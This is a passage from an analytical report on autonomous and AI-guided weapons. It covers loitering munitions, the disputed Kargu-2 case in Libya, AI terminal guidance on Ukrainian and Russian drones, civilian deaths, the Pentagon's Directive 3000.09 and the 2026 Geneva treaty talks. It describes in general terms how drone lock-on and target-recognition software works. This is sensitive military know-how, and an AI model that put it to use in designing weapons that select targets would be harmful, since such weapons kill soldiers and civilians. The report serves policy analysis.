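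Manufacturers of loitering munitions also generally say that a person must approve a strike, according to Bode and Watts, who studied 24 models. IAI's Mini Harpy can home in on radars, as the original Harpy does, but the company told Janes that operators can stop an attack at any stage. In 2021 IAI announced more than $100 million in contracts with new customers for Harops and a smaller drone (Janes, 2021).

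Much of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest, and it describes how the weapons are supposed to work. Bode and Watts believe that some loitering munitions could already select and strike targets without an operator, but they do not claim to know whether anyone has used that ability. Hammes describes many of them as "a software upgrade away from autonomy". If that is right, Scharre's explanation is true of how armed forces use these weapons, but we can infer little from it about how quickly that could change.

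Buyers accepted autonomy for some targets, so distrust of the software is a weaker explanation than it seems for why other weapons were withdrawn or never used. Britain's Brimstone missile can search an area for armoured vehicles without an operator. It does not loiter, so Scharre's count left it out. Its radar reportedly distinguishes armoured vehicles from buses, cars and buildings, and someone has to judge before launch whether civilians or friendly forces are in the area. In 2016 IAI unveiled a new version of the Harpy that can detect a wider range of radars. Taiwan began producing the Chien Hsiang, which closely resembles the Harpy, in 2019 and planned to build 104. These weapons all attack radars or armoured vehicles, which software can recognise fairly easily and civilians rarely own.

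Barry Watts wondered in 2007 whether China would share the reluctance of American officers. China had bought the Harpy in 1994, so it evidently had no absolute objection to such a weapon. But Turkey and South Korea, both American allies, had bought it too, so the purchase is not evidence that China's attitude was unusual.

Of Scharre's arguments, the one about waste has weakened the most. It applies to a Harpy that cost South Korea half a million dollars, but not to the cheap attack drones that Russia and Ukraine now use in huge numbers. When jamming cuts the link to a cheap drone, the drone is probably lost anyway, so an army wastes little by letting the software try to finish the attack. The risk of hitting the wrong person is still as serious as it was with an expensive munition.

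## Drones that complete an attack without their operator: Libya and Ukraine

In 2021, news reports around the world presented the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor Turkish loitering munition, as possibly the first drone to attack people without an order. The reports were based on a few sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) about fighting near Tripoli in 2020. The panel was monitoring an arms embargo, which Turkey had broken by sending warships, air defences and drones to Libya's internationally recognised government. With this help, the government's forces drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, an eastern Libyan commander who had besieged Tripoli.

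### What the panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The panel reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It described the attackers as "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and gave the Kargu-2 as an example of the second kind. It said Turkey's side had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

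The word "or" leaves it unclear whether a Kargu-2 attacked anyone, because Turkey had also supplied larger drones that pilots fly by remote control, and the panel did not say which kind attacked whom. The remark about programming describes what the Kargu-2 could do without a link, and does not report that it ever did so. The panel also named no victim of a Kargu-2. The "significant casualties" in its next paragraph were Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The date is uncertain too. The press placed the attacks in March 2020, but the government did not announce its offensive until 27 March, and the panel first identified the delivery of the Kargu-2 two months later.

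The headlines included The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* and Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. Both used "may", but nothing in the panel's account supports the second headline's suggestion that soldiers were killed. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) was more careful, noting that the panel had not specified whether anyone died.

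The manufacturer, STM, has given conflicting accounts. According to The Independent, it had advertised that the Kargu-2 used machine learning to select and engage targets. KPBS (2021) reported that the drone could fly either autonomously or under manual control. After the panel's report, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously (Shephard Media, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, 2021). Because the advertised claim helps STM sell drones and the denial helps it avoid blame, neither settles what happened in Libya.

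The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons that had reached the government's side, and the Harpy could already attack radars unaided. A confirmed Kargu-2 attack might therefore not have been the first by an autonomous weapon. The weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Live Science that the artificial intelligence was what was potentially new. For estimating a base rate, the Kargu-2 is evidence that such drones were on sale and had reached a war by 2020, but it shouldn't count as a known autonomous killing.

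### Jamming and the last 500 metres

In Ukraine, software regularly finishes attacks that a pilot has begun. Both armies use huge numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive drones that pilots steer by live video. A jammer overwhelms the radio link with noise, so the pilot loses the picture and the drone goes off course. The link is also weakest near the target, where the drone is far from its pilot and close to the ground.

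In the remedy the Kyiv Independent describes, the pilot clicks on a target, such as an air-defence launcher, while the video still works. The software then keeps finding the same object in the camera's pictures and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. A decent digital camera uses a similar technique to keep a moving subject in focus.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test near Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes such drones. An employee drove a car while a pilot steered the drone towards it and selected it as the target. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew to the car by itself. The software controls about the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds. This is terminal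 guidance, so the weapon is semi-autonomous by the American definition, although nobody can stop it once the link is lost.

Soldiers in Ukraine say they use this software because of jamming, much as Scharre had expected. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said the drone would never have reached it without the extra guidance.

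A drone can also avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and commands without radio. A pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that fibre-optic drones would probably become more common, and called the AI targeting that the brigade had tested "raw, unfinished tech". Manufacturers also have reasons for autonomy that are unrelated to jamming, such as needing fewer pilots. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV force by a hundred.

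### How much guidance improves the hit rate

The Fourth Law's terminal guidance module costs about $50, and NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, had reportedly delivered more than 50,000 modules by early 2026.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the drones' success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but that is true only if the starting rate was 20 per cent, since a rise from 10 to 70 per cent is sevenfold. The higher rate also uses a generous definition of success, because Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at an exact point on the target.

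Estimates for drones without guidance modules vary even more. Azhnyuk, quoted by WhoWhatWhy, said only about 10 per cent of human-controlled attack drones hit their targets. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the rate had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Unlike the official, Azhnyuk sells guidance modules and so has a commercial interest in a low figure for drones without them. The two may also have been talking about different units, targets or months.

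Buying the modules could make sense for an army even if the manufacturers greatly exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits 40 per cent of the time, so each hit costs $1,250. Adding a $50 module leaves the cost per hit unchanged if the hit rate rises to 44 per cent, and lowers it to about $730 if the rate rises to 75 per cent. The small improvement needed to break even helps explain why the modules spread before anyone published a controlled comparison.

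### From holding a target to finding one

The same camera and computer can take over more of the work:

| What a person does | What the software does | American category |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a target and clicks on it | Keeps the drone on that target | Semi-autonomous |
| Picks one of the objects the software has marked | Spots possible targets, then keeps the drone on the chosen one | Semi-autonomous |
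| Chooses an area and a kind of target | Finds a matching object and attacks it | Autonomous |

Ukrainians were using software of the kind in the second row by October 2026. A user quoted in Мартищенко's *Знайшов* said the software draws a square around a target a kilometre away, which the pilot may not be able to see. The pilot still makes the choice but has little basis for disagreeing with the software, so automation bias is a particular risk.

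Ukraine's new interceptor drones also leave the choice of target to a person. They attack Shaheds, the long-range drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. In InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, explained that the operator picks a Shahed on a screen and clicks once. The interceptor then flies towards it, recognises it and steers into it. Fedorov said the technology automated 95 per cent of the process, but the remaining 5 per cent included selecting the target, so the interceptor is a semi-autonomous weapon.

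Longer-range drones are harder to classify. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports that an operator controls the drone until it reaches a designated part of the map, where onboard software takes over navigation and targeting. Ukraine's defence ministry says this is because satellite navigation is jammed and air defences make predictable routes dangerous. The drone's classification depends on whether an operator has already picked a particular target in that area.

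Moving a drone from the second row of the table to the third may need no new hardware, because a developer can remove the step in which the pilot confirms the target. The remaining difficulty is recognising targets. The Fourth Law trains its software on hours of combat footage to recognise cars, armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Targeting people is more sensitive, because a camera may not show whether someone is a soldier, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender. The Lowdown Blog (2026) reported in June that SkyFall, another Ukrainian manufacturer, was quietly testing software that singles people out.

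### How many are in use

In mid-2025 neither side was using AI drones at scale, according to a finding quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. Large-scale use soon followed. Trench Art dates it to 2025 for AI targeting on short-range FPV drones, and to 2026 for fixed-wing drones that strike farther behind the front. By September 2026, Ukrainian forces had more than 70 types of weapon that used AI or machine vision to hit targets, according to defence ministry figures in Шподарева's *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (2026). The ministry also said that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but it gave no starting number, so the increase doesn't show how many hits there were.

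The best figure for a single weapon is for the Hornet, an American-designed loitering munition. An unnamed defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, or roughly 110 a day. Each costs $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. At that price, 10,000 Hornets cost about $60 million, enough for about 115 Harpys at the price South Korea paid.

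Janes lists the Hornet's camera system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, and its source said that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. But that could mean the software stayed locked on a target an operator had chosen. The figure shows that weapons with some ability to attack by themselves are in mass use, but not how many of those attacks were autonomous.

Russia has developed similar weapons. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), the developers of Russia's Tyuvik drone say that it strikes targets autonomously after operators have identified them. It navigates by stored maps and image recognition, so it doesn't need satellites or a pilot's commands. Ukrainian officers noticed more Russian drones with AI in May 2025, but the institute found that both countries had difficulty developing such drones.

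### Reports of drones that chose their own targets

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without any human direction in a 2024 test. The headline was *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, a title the Oxford Internet Institute also used (2026). Reports about Libya had also claimed a first five years earlier.

The story came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters in the test flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator Mode" in which they were to attack any target they found in a set area. They had no video link, so nobody saw what they did. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських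 військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones that inspected the area afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the company concluded that its drones had killed them.

That is weak evidence, because artillery and piloted drones also kill soldiers at the front, and it is seldom possible to tell from the air which weapon killed someone. Kokhanovskyy also had a commercial interest in the story. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat, but nobody has confirmed Kokhanovskyy's account. It is more specific than the claim about the Kargu-2, since it comes from someone involved and describes a particular test. His company did not repeat the test, and a Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots used only semi-autonomous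 drones.

A Russian attack on the south-eastern city of Zaporizhzhia left more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) cites Ukrainian officers and drone experts who said that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and then choose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

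The investigators had examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars and are widely available from resellers. The data were not encrypted, so the investigators could see pictures of the terrain that helped the drone stay on course. They said the code also showed which objects the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

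A missing antenna shows that no pilot was steering by radio, but not that the drone recognised targets, since a drone following stored pictures to a fixed point wouldn't need an antenna either. The main evidence that these drones recognised targets is therefore the code, and the people who examined it work for a country at war with Russia. Nvidia confirmed from journalists' photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but the photographs can't show what software the computers ran. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the published pictures don't include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

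Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. It is less clear whether the drone was autonomous by the American definition. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software chose only where to hit it, but if the target was a propane tank, the drone selected it. In either case, people had decided to attack a civilian petrol station, and the drone killed its victims after hitting a wall on the way. The attack would have been unlawful even if the drone could recognise propane tanks perfectly.

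After leaving office, Fedorov said Ukraine had tested drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. By late August 2026 there were no reports of deaths from those attacks. Together, these accounts make it likely that both countries have tried autonomous drones in combat, but they do not establish that either uses them routinely. President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to NPR.

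### Approval in wartime

Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed group that supports defence inventors, tested terminal guidance from seven manufacturers in 2026. As Шподарева reports, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase.

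Such a short test can weed out products that don't work, but it can't measure how well the others work. A drone that hits with probability *p* on each attempt has a 3*p*² − 2*p*³ chance of at least two hits in three. One that hits half the time therefore has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and one that hits 80 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance. Two or three flights at one type of vehicle also give almost no information about rare mistakes, such as switching to a civilian car that crosses the drone's path.

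Fedorov said that the manufacturer of the Shahed interceptor took it from prototype to successful combat use in less than a year. Phalanx took seven years from its first trials at sea to the first production guns, and Aegis took nine from its trials ship to the first cruiser. Comparing them exaggerates how much war speeds up development, because a small drone is much simpler than either system, and a weapon's first success in combat comes well before it is standard equipment. The Mk 24 torpedo, which took 17 months in wartime, may be a fairer comparison.

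Production can grow just as fast. The Hornet's manufacturer agreed to supply drones to Ukraine in July 2025, and about a year later Ukrainian forces were using thousands of Hornets a month. Software can change even faster. Azhnyuk told WhoWhatWhy that an update could spread across the battlefield overnight. So a test in September may be a poor guide to how the same drone behaves in December, especially if an update lets it look for targets by itself.

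Most of the evidence about Russia's approach comes from Ukraine. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in attacks on the city of Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, with petrol stations and military recruitment centres among the targets. If they are right, one of these tests killed three civilians about two months after the testing began. Some of the drones failed to explode, which suggests that Russia was using them before they were reliable.

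### Mistakes and civilian deaths

There is no good estimate of how often these drones hit the wrong person or object. The United Nations counted 286 civilians killed and 1,388 injured in Ukraine in July 2025, and attributed nearly 40 per cent of these casualties to long-range weapons (Good Morning America, 2025). That category combines missiles with loitering munitions and does not separate drones by how they were guided. Ukrainian drones also kill civilians. Novikov (2026) reported that debris from them killed six people in a small Russian town on the Black Sea in August 2026, but did not indicate whether AI guidance played a part.

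Some experts quoted by Kramer argue that AI could reduce such deaths, because a drone that can see its target may be safer than an artillery shell that hits whatever is where it lands. Terminal guidance might also stop a jammed drone from crashing somewhere at random. But a higher hit rate does not necessarily mean fewer civilian deaths. An army may launch more attacks if guidance makes them cheaper, and guidance also makes a drone more likely to hit a vehicle it has locked on to by mistake.

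Even a low error rate could mean many mistakes. If the software chose the target in 5,000 of the 10,000 Hornet attacks and was wrong in 1 per cent of those, there would have been 50 mistaken attacks in three months, far more than the known accidents of Phalanx and Patriot combined. Investigators were able to reconstruct some of the Phalanx and Patriot accidents from radar recordings and crew interviews, but a drone that loses its video link and then destroys itself may leave its own side with no record of what it hit.

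## The American approval rule and the treaty talks in Geneva

Governments agreed on rules for drifting mines after these had sunk neutral ships, and banned anti-personnel mines after decades of civilian deaths. The United States, by contrast, wrote its policy on autonomous weapons before it had much experience with the kind that searches for targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, according to Breaking Defense (2023). At the time, no American weapon known to be in service loitered over an area and picked its own targets. A year later, diplomats in Geneva agreed to start discussing such weapons, and they were still discussing them in November 2026.

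### Why the Pentagon wrote the directive

The directive's stated aim was to make failures rarer and less harmful, especially those that lead to an "unintended engagement", an attack on people or objects the operators did not mean to hit. But the Pentagon was also under pressure to use more autonomy. The Federation of American Scientists noted that in the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board had urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". The directive let officials approve autonomous weapons as well as stop them.

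Congress had passed no law on autonomous weapons. By 2016 the directive had become the country's policy by default, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon can therefore rewrite the policy without a vote in Congress.

### What the directive requires

The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Designers must allow for "appropriate" human judgment. The armed services must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and test again after changing the software. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

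The controls must also make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself. Clearer controls might have prevented the Patriot launch at an American F/A-18 in 2003, which the officer in charge apparently did not intend.

The directive calls for the risk of unintended engagements to be reduced to "acceptable levels," not to the lowest level possible, while the weapon still does its job. It gives no figure for what is acceptable.

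Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before entering service. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff carry out each review. In the first, they check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also check the testing plans and a preliminary legal opinion. In the second, they check that the tests have taken place, that the operators are properly trained, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Horowitz calls this a simple checklist based on rules that already existed.

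A weapon needs a new review if its developers substantially change its algorithms, its targets or the conditions in which it will operate. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

### Which weapons skip the senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the approval rule. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or drones, as long as they attack only objects, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers. The table shows how these rules would apply to weapons from earlier cases if American forces proposed them today.

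| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | No | An operator supervises it, and it defends a crewed ship |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | No | An operator supervises it, and it defends a base with people on it |
| Drone that stays locked on a target its pilot clicked on | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Harpy searching for radars | Yes | It is autonomous and does not defend a base, ship or vehicle |
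| Tomahawk searching for any enemy warship | Yes | It is autonomous and does not defend a base, ship or vehicle |
| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Yes | The exemptions for defensive weapons do not cover human targets |
| Sea mine | No | The directive does not apply to mines |

The exempt weapons include Phalanx and Patriot, the two American weapons with known fatal accidents in an automatic mode. Horowitz argues that ordinary reviews are enough to keep defensive weapons safe. Patriot's history before the directive gives reason to doubt this, because tests had shown its software misclassifying aircraft and the crews never heard about it. Still, the higher number of accidents among exempt weapons does not prove that they are more dangerous than weapons that search for targets, because hundreds of ships and batteries have used exempt weapons for decades, while the United States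 has fielded hardly any of the other kind.

The directive also covers software updates that could let an existing drone look for its own targets, which is the easiest change to make in Ukraine. An American drone with such an update would need senior review, because the directive counts an autonomous version of a non-autonomous weapon as a new system.

### The 2023 revision and the "human in the loop"

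The Pentagon must revise, extend or cancel each of its directives every ten years. Horowitz gives two other reasons for updating this one. Jamming in Ukraine had shown why forces might need weapons that work without a radio link. Advocacy groups also seemed to think that the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside it believed the directive banned them.

The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense. It added the AI ethical principles the department had adopted in 2020, a flowchart showing which weapons need senior review, and a working group to advise on the reviews. The policy hardly changed. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's account, said the core was the same, and the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, found the two versions remarkably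 similar.

The American directive requires an informed human decision before force is used, but that decision can come well before the weapon finds its target. Officials and journalists often say that the policy requires a "human in the loop", which most people take to mean that someone approves each attack. Horowitz points out that the directive has never required this and that the current version deliberately leaves the phrase out.

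His example is a future air-to-air missile with AI image recognition, fired where jamming has cut communications. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot launches the missile, which then finds a target after nobody can call it off. In his view, the commander and the pilot have supplied the human judgment. In a harder example, a commander sends uncrewed jets into a war zone to attack enemy bombers, and the jets fire when they identify one, but the commander is still responsible for what they hit.

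In June 2026, however, a defence official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also quotes Horowitz, but does not point out the contradiction. The official may have meant only that a person always authorises the mission, which Horowitz also believes. If so, the statement leaves open whether anyone approves the particular target, which is the question most people have in mind.

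I think Horowitz is right about what the directive requires. I am less sure that judgment exercised before launch is enough, because it is limited by what the commander knows about what the weapon will meet. A crew that fired the anti-ship Tomahawk might not know about a neutral ship near its target. Horowitz partly accepts this limit. He expects such weapons to work best in uncluttered surroundings, against ships or aircraft, and finds it much harder to imagine one that could determine whether a person is a lawful target.

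### How many weapons have been through senior review

No weapon system is publicly known to have gone through the review. In September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review "with regard to any particular weapon system".

This could mean that no weapon has ever needed the review, or that officials have approved some in secret. Developers may also have kept an operator in charge of choosing targets so that their weapons stayed exempt. The Pentagon should know which explanation is right, because the directive requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the rule is, because they don't know how many weapons have been reviewed or how many were rejected.

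### The push for speed in 2026

In January 2026, the Pentagon said in a memo that it would become an "AI-first" force in all its components. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that does not do quite what people intend. The department also planned to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association called "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

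On 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to using AI quickly (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and called for annual reviews after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before.

The order does not tell the Pentagon to abolish the senior review, and it also asks for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. An update could therefore loosen the directive or tighten it. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date in six months, which is an argument for the yearly review.

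Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego worried more about the deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to accidental attacks on American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host American bases, and that those countries might then close the bases or their airspace. An enemy that wanted this to happen could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk, and how it would prevent fratricide caused by decision-support systems as well as by weapons.

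The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan wrote about it. By early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a new directive, although the Pentagon was setting deadlines for its planned Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version it has not released. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 version still applies.

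### What the auditors found

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten Pentagon AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results. The auditors questioned ten officials who worked on projects that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and helping with tactical decisions.

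They asked about six tenets for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Most of the officials' teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects once they were in use. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in real operations, which may be a good sign, since a team has to look for risks before it can reduce them.

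Four of the ten projects the auditors examined did not follow the guidelines, but the sample is too small to give a reliable estimate for the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Some of the projects were at an early stage and may yet comply. But the officials were describing their own work, which usually makes answers more flattering.

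The tenets are also separate from Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who led the GAO review, explained that they came in a memo and were not binding. Not all of the ten projects were weapons, and the survey did not establish that any had broken the directive. But if an autonomous weapon needs senior review, someone must arrange monitoring before it enters service, so a weapon could not yet pass that review if the official responsible did not know whether it would be monitored.

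The Pentagon also had few people to explain the guidelines. Its responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the staffing problem and clarify the duties of the office that oversees AI rules. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

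### Proposals in Congress

A Senate committee had meanwhile proposed turning much of the directive into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but would also make the existing review process a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. It would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

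The draft describes the equipment operators need more precisely than the directive does, but NOTUS notes that it still does not define human judgment. For example, a weapon might have a working stop button but give its operator only two seconds to press it.

The most useful proposal for working out how often autonomous weapons fail is a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Weapons would also have to keep data on how they selected their targets, which investigators lacked after the second Patriot shooting. The record would also need to include hours of operation or the number of attacks, so that analysts could calculate rates.

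The law would require the Pentagon's testing office to check that the weapons work against a realistic enemy. That could add to the office's work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, proposed separate bills. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Another Senate bill refers to the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy as it stood on 1 January 2025, so the bill would still refer to that version if the Pentagon later rewrote the strategy. Horowitz told NOTUS he was not very worried about the new directive because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he also saw a chance for Congress to write the human role into law.

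On 22 October, the defence bill was still open to changes. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, was urging Congress to add stronger AI rules. If Congress passes the committee's version, a later secretary of defense could no longer drop the review just by rewriting a directive.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

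The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty on weapons that are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. Its 128 members agreed in 2013 to examine autonomous weapons and held meetings of experts in 2014 and 2015. A formal group of government experts later took over the discussions and has been drafting a text.

The members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that all the others support. This protects countries from rules they have rejected, but it also lets those with the most to lose from a limit weaken or stop it.

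#### Arguments for and against a treaty

Some countries want a binding treaty. Before the conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. If all 98 are members of the convention, they make up 77 per cent of its members, though being open to a treaty is a weaker commitment than supporting one.

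These countries argue that the laws of war were written for people who choose their targets, and do not deal properly with software that does so. The ICRC also wants a binding treaty. Its paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, written before the conference, argued that such weapons were spreading quickly.

According to Jurist, a legal news service, Russia says that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that any discussion must take account of countries' defence interests, while the United States prefers voluntary standards. Both positions, as reported, would leave governments free to develop the weapons.

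Russia's argument is strong for deliberate attacks on civilians, which are unlawful whether a person or software steers the drone. It is weaker when a commander has a lawful aim but cannot know which object the weapon will hit, because the existing rules do not specify how much uncertainty is acceptable.

Opponents of a complete ban also argue that it would not work. According to a 2016 summary by the Congressional Research Service, they say that civilian companies are developing much of the technology anyway, that rivals would not agree to a ban or would cheat, and that "fully autonomous" is too vague to enforce. They add that autonomous weapons might eventually obey the laws of war better than existing ones. Supporters answer that sceptics raised similar objections to bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, but governments negotiated those bans anyway. They also say that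 a ban can slow development even in countries that do not join.

The most serious objection to a treaty seems to me to be that compliance would be hard to check. An inspector can count landmines in a warehouse, but cannot tell from a drone's casing whether its software requires a pilot to choose the target.

#### "Meaningful control" or "appropriate judgment"

In September 2025, 42 countries issued a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Horowitz explains that the United States has always opposed this phrase because it implies closer supervision than people have over many existing guided weapons.

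Other governments' positions overlap with both sides. Britain's rules for military AI use the phrase "appropriate human oversight", which resembles the American wording, but its broader policy also uses "meaningful human control". Agreeing on a phrase would therefore settle little unless governments also agreed on what an operator must know and be able to do.

#### The compromise of 21 November 2026

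António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, had wanted governments to launch treaty negotiations by the end of 2026. On 21 November, after a week-long conference, they agreed instead that the expert group would "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished.

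Jurist's headline attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), is more cautious about who was responsible. In it, activists accuse military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, while advocacy groups put most of the blame on Russia. Given the two countries' positions, it is very likely that neither would have accepted a mandate for a binding treaty. The reports do not show which of them objected to which wording, or whether other countries were content to let them object.

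Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately. Both reactions are reasonable, because governments now have a deadline for a text, which they lacked before, but any one of them can still prevent it from becoming a treaty in 2028. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the United States could not join without the Senate's approval.

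Supporters of a treaty could take the negotiations elsewhere, as governments did for the Ottawa Convention. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded them that they had another procedural option if the conference could not reach consensus. Moving the talks would avoid a veto, but would probably leave out Russia and the United States, whose weapons the treaty's supporters most want to limit.

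## Software that proposes targets: Maven and the Israeli systems

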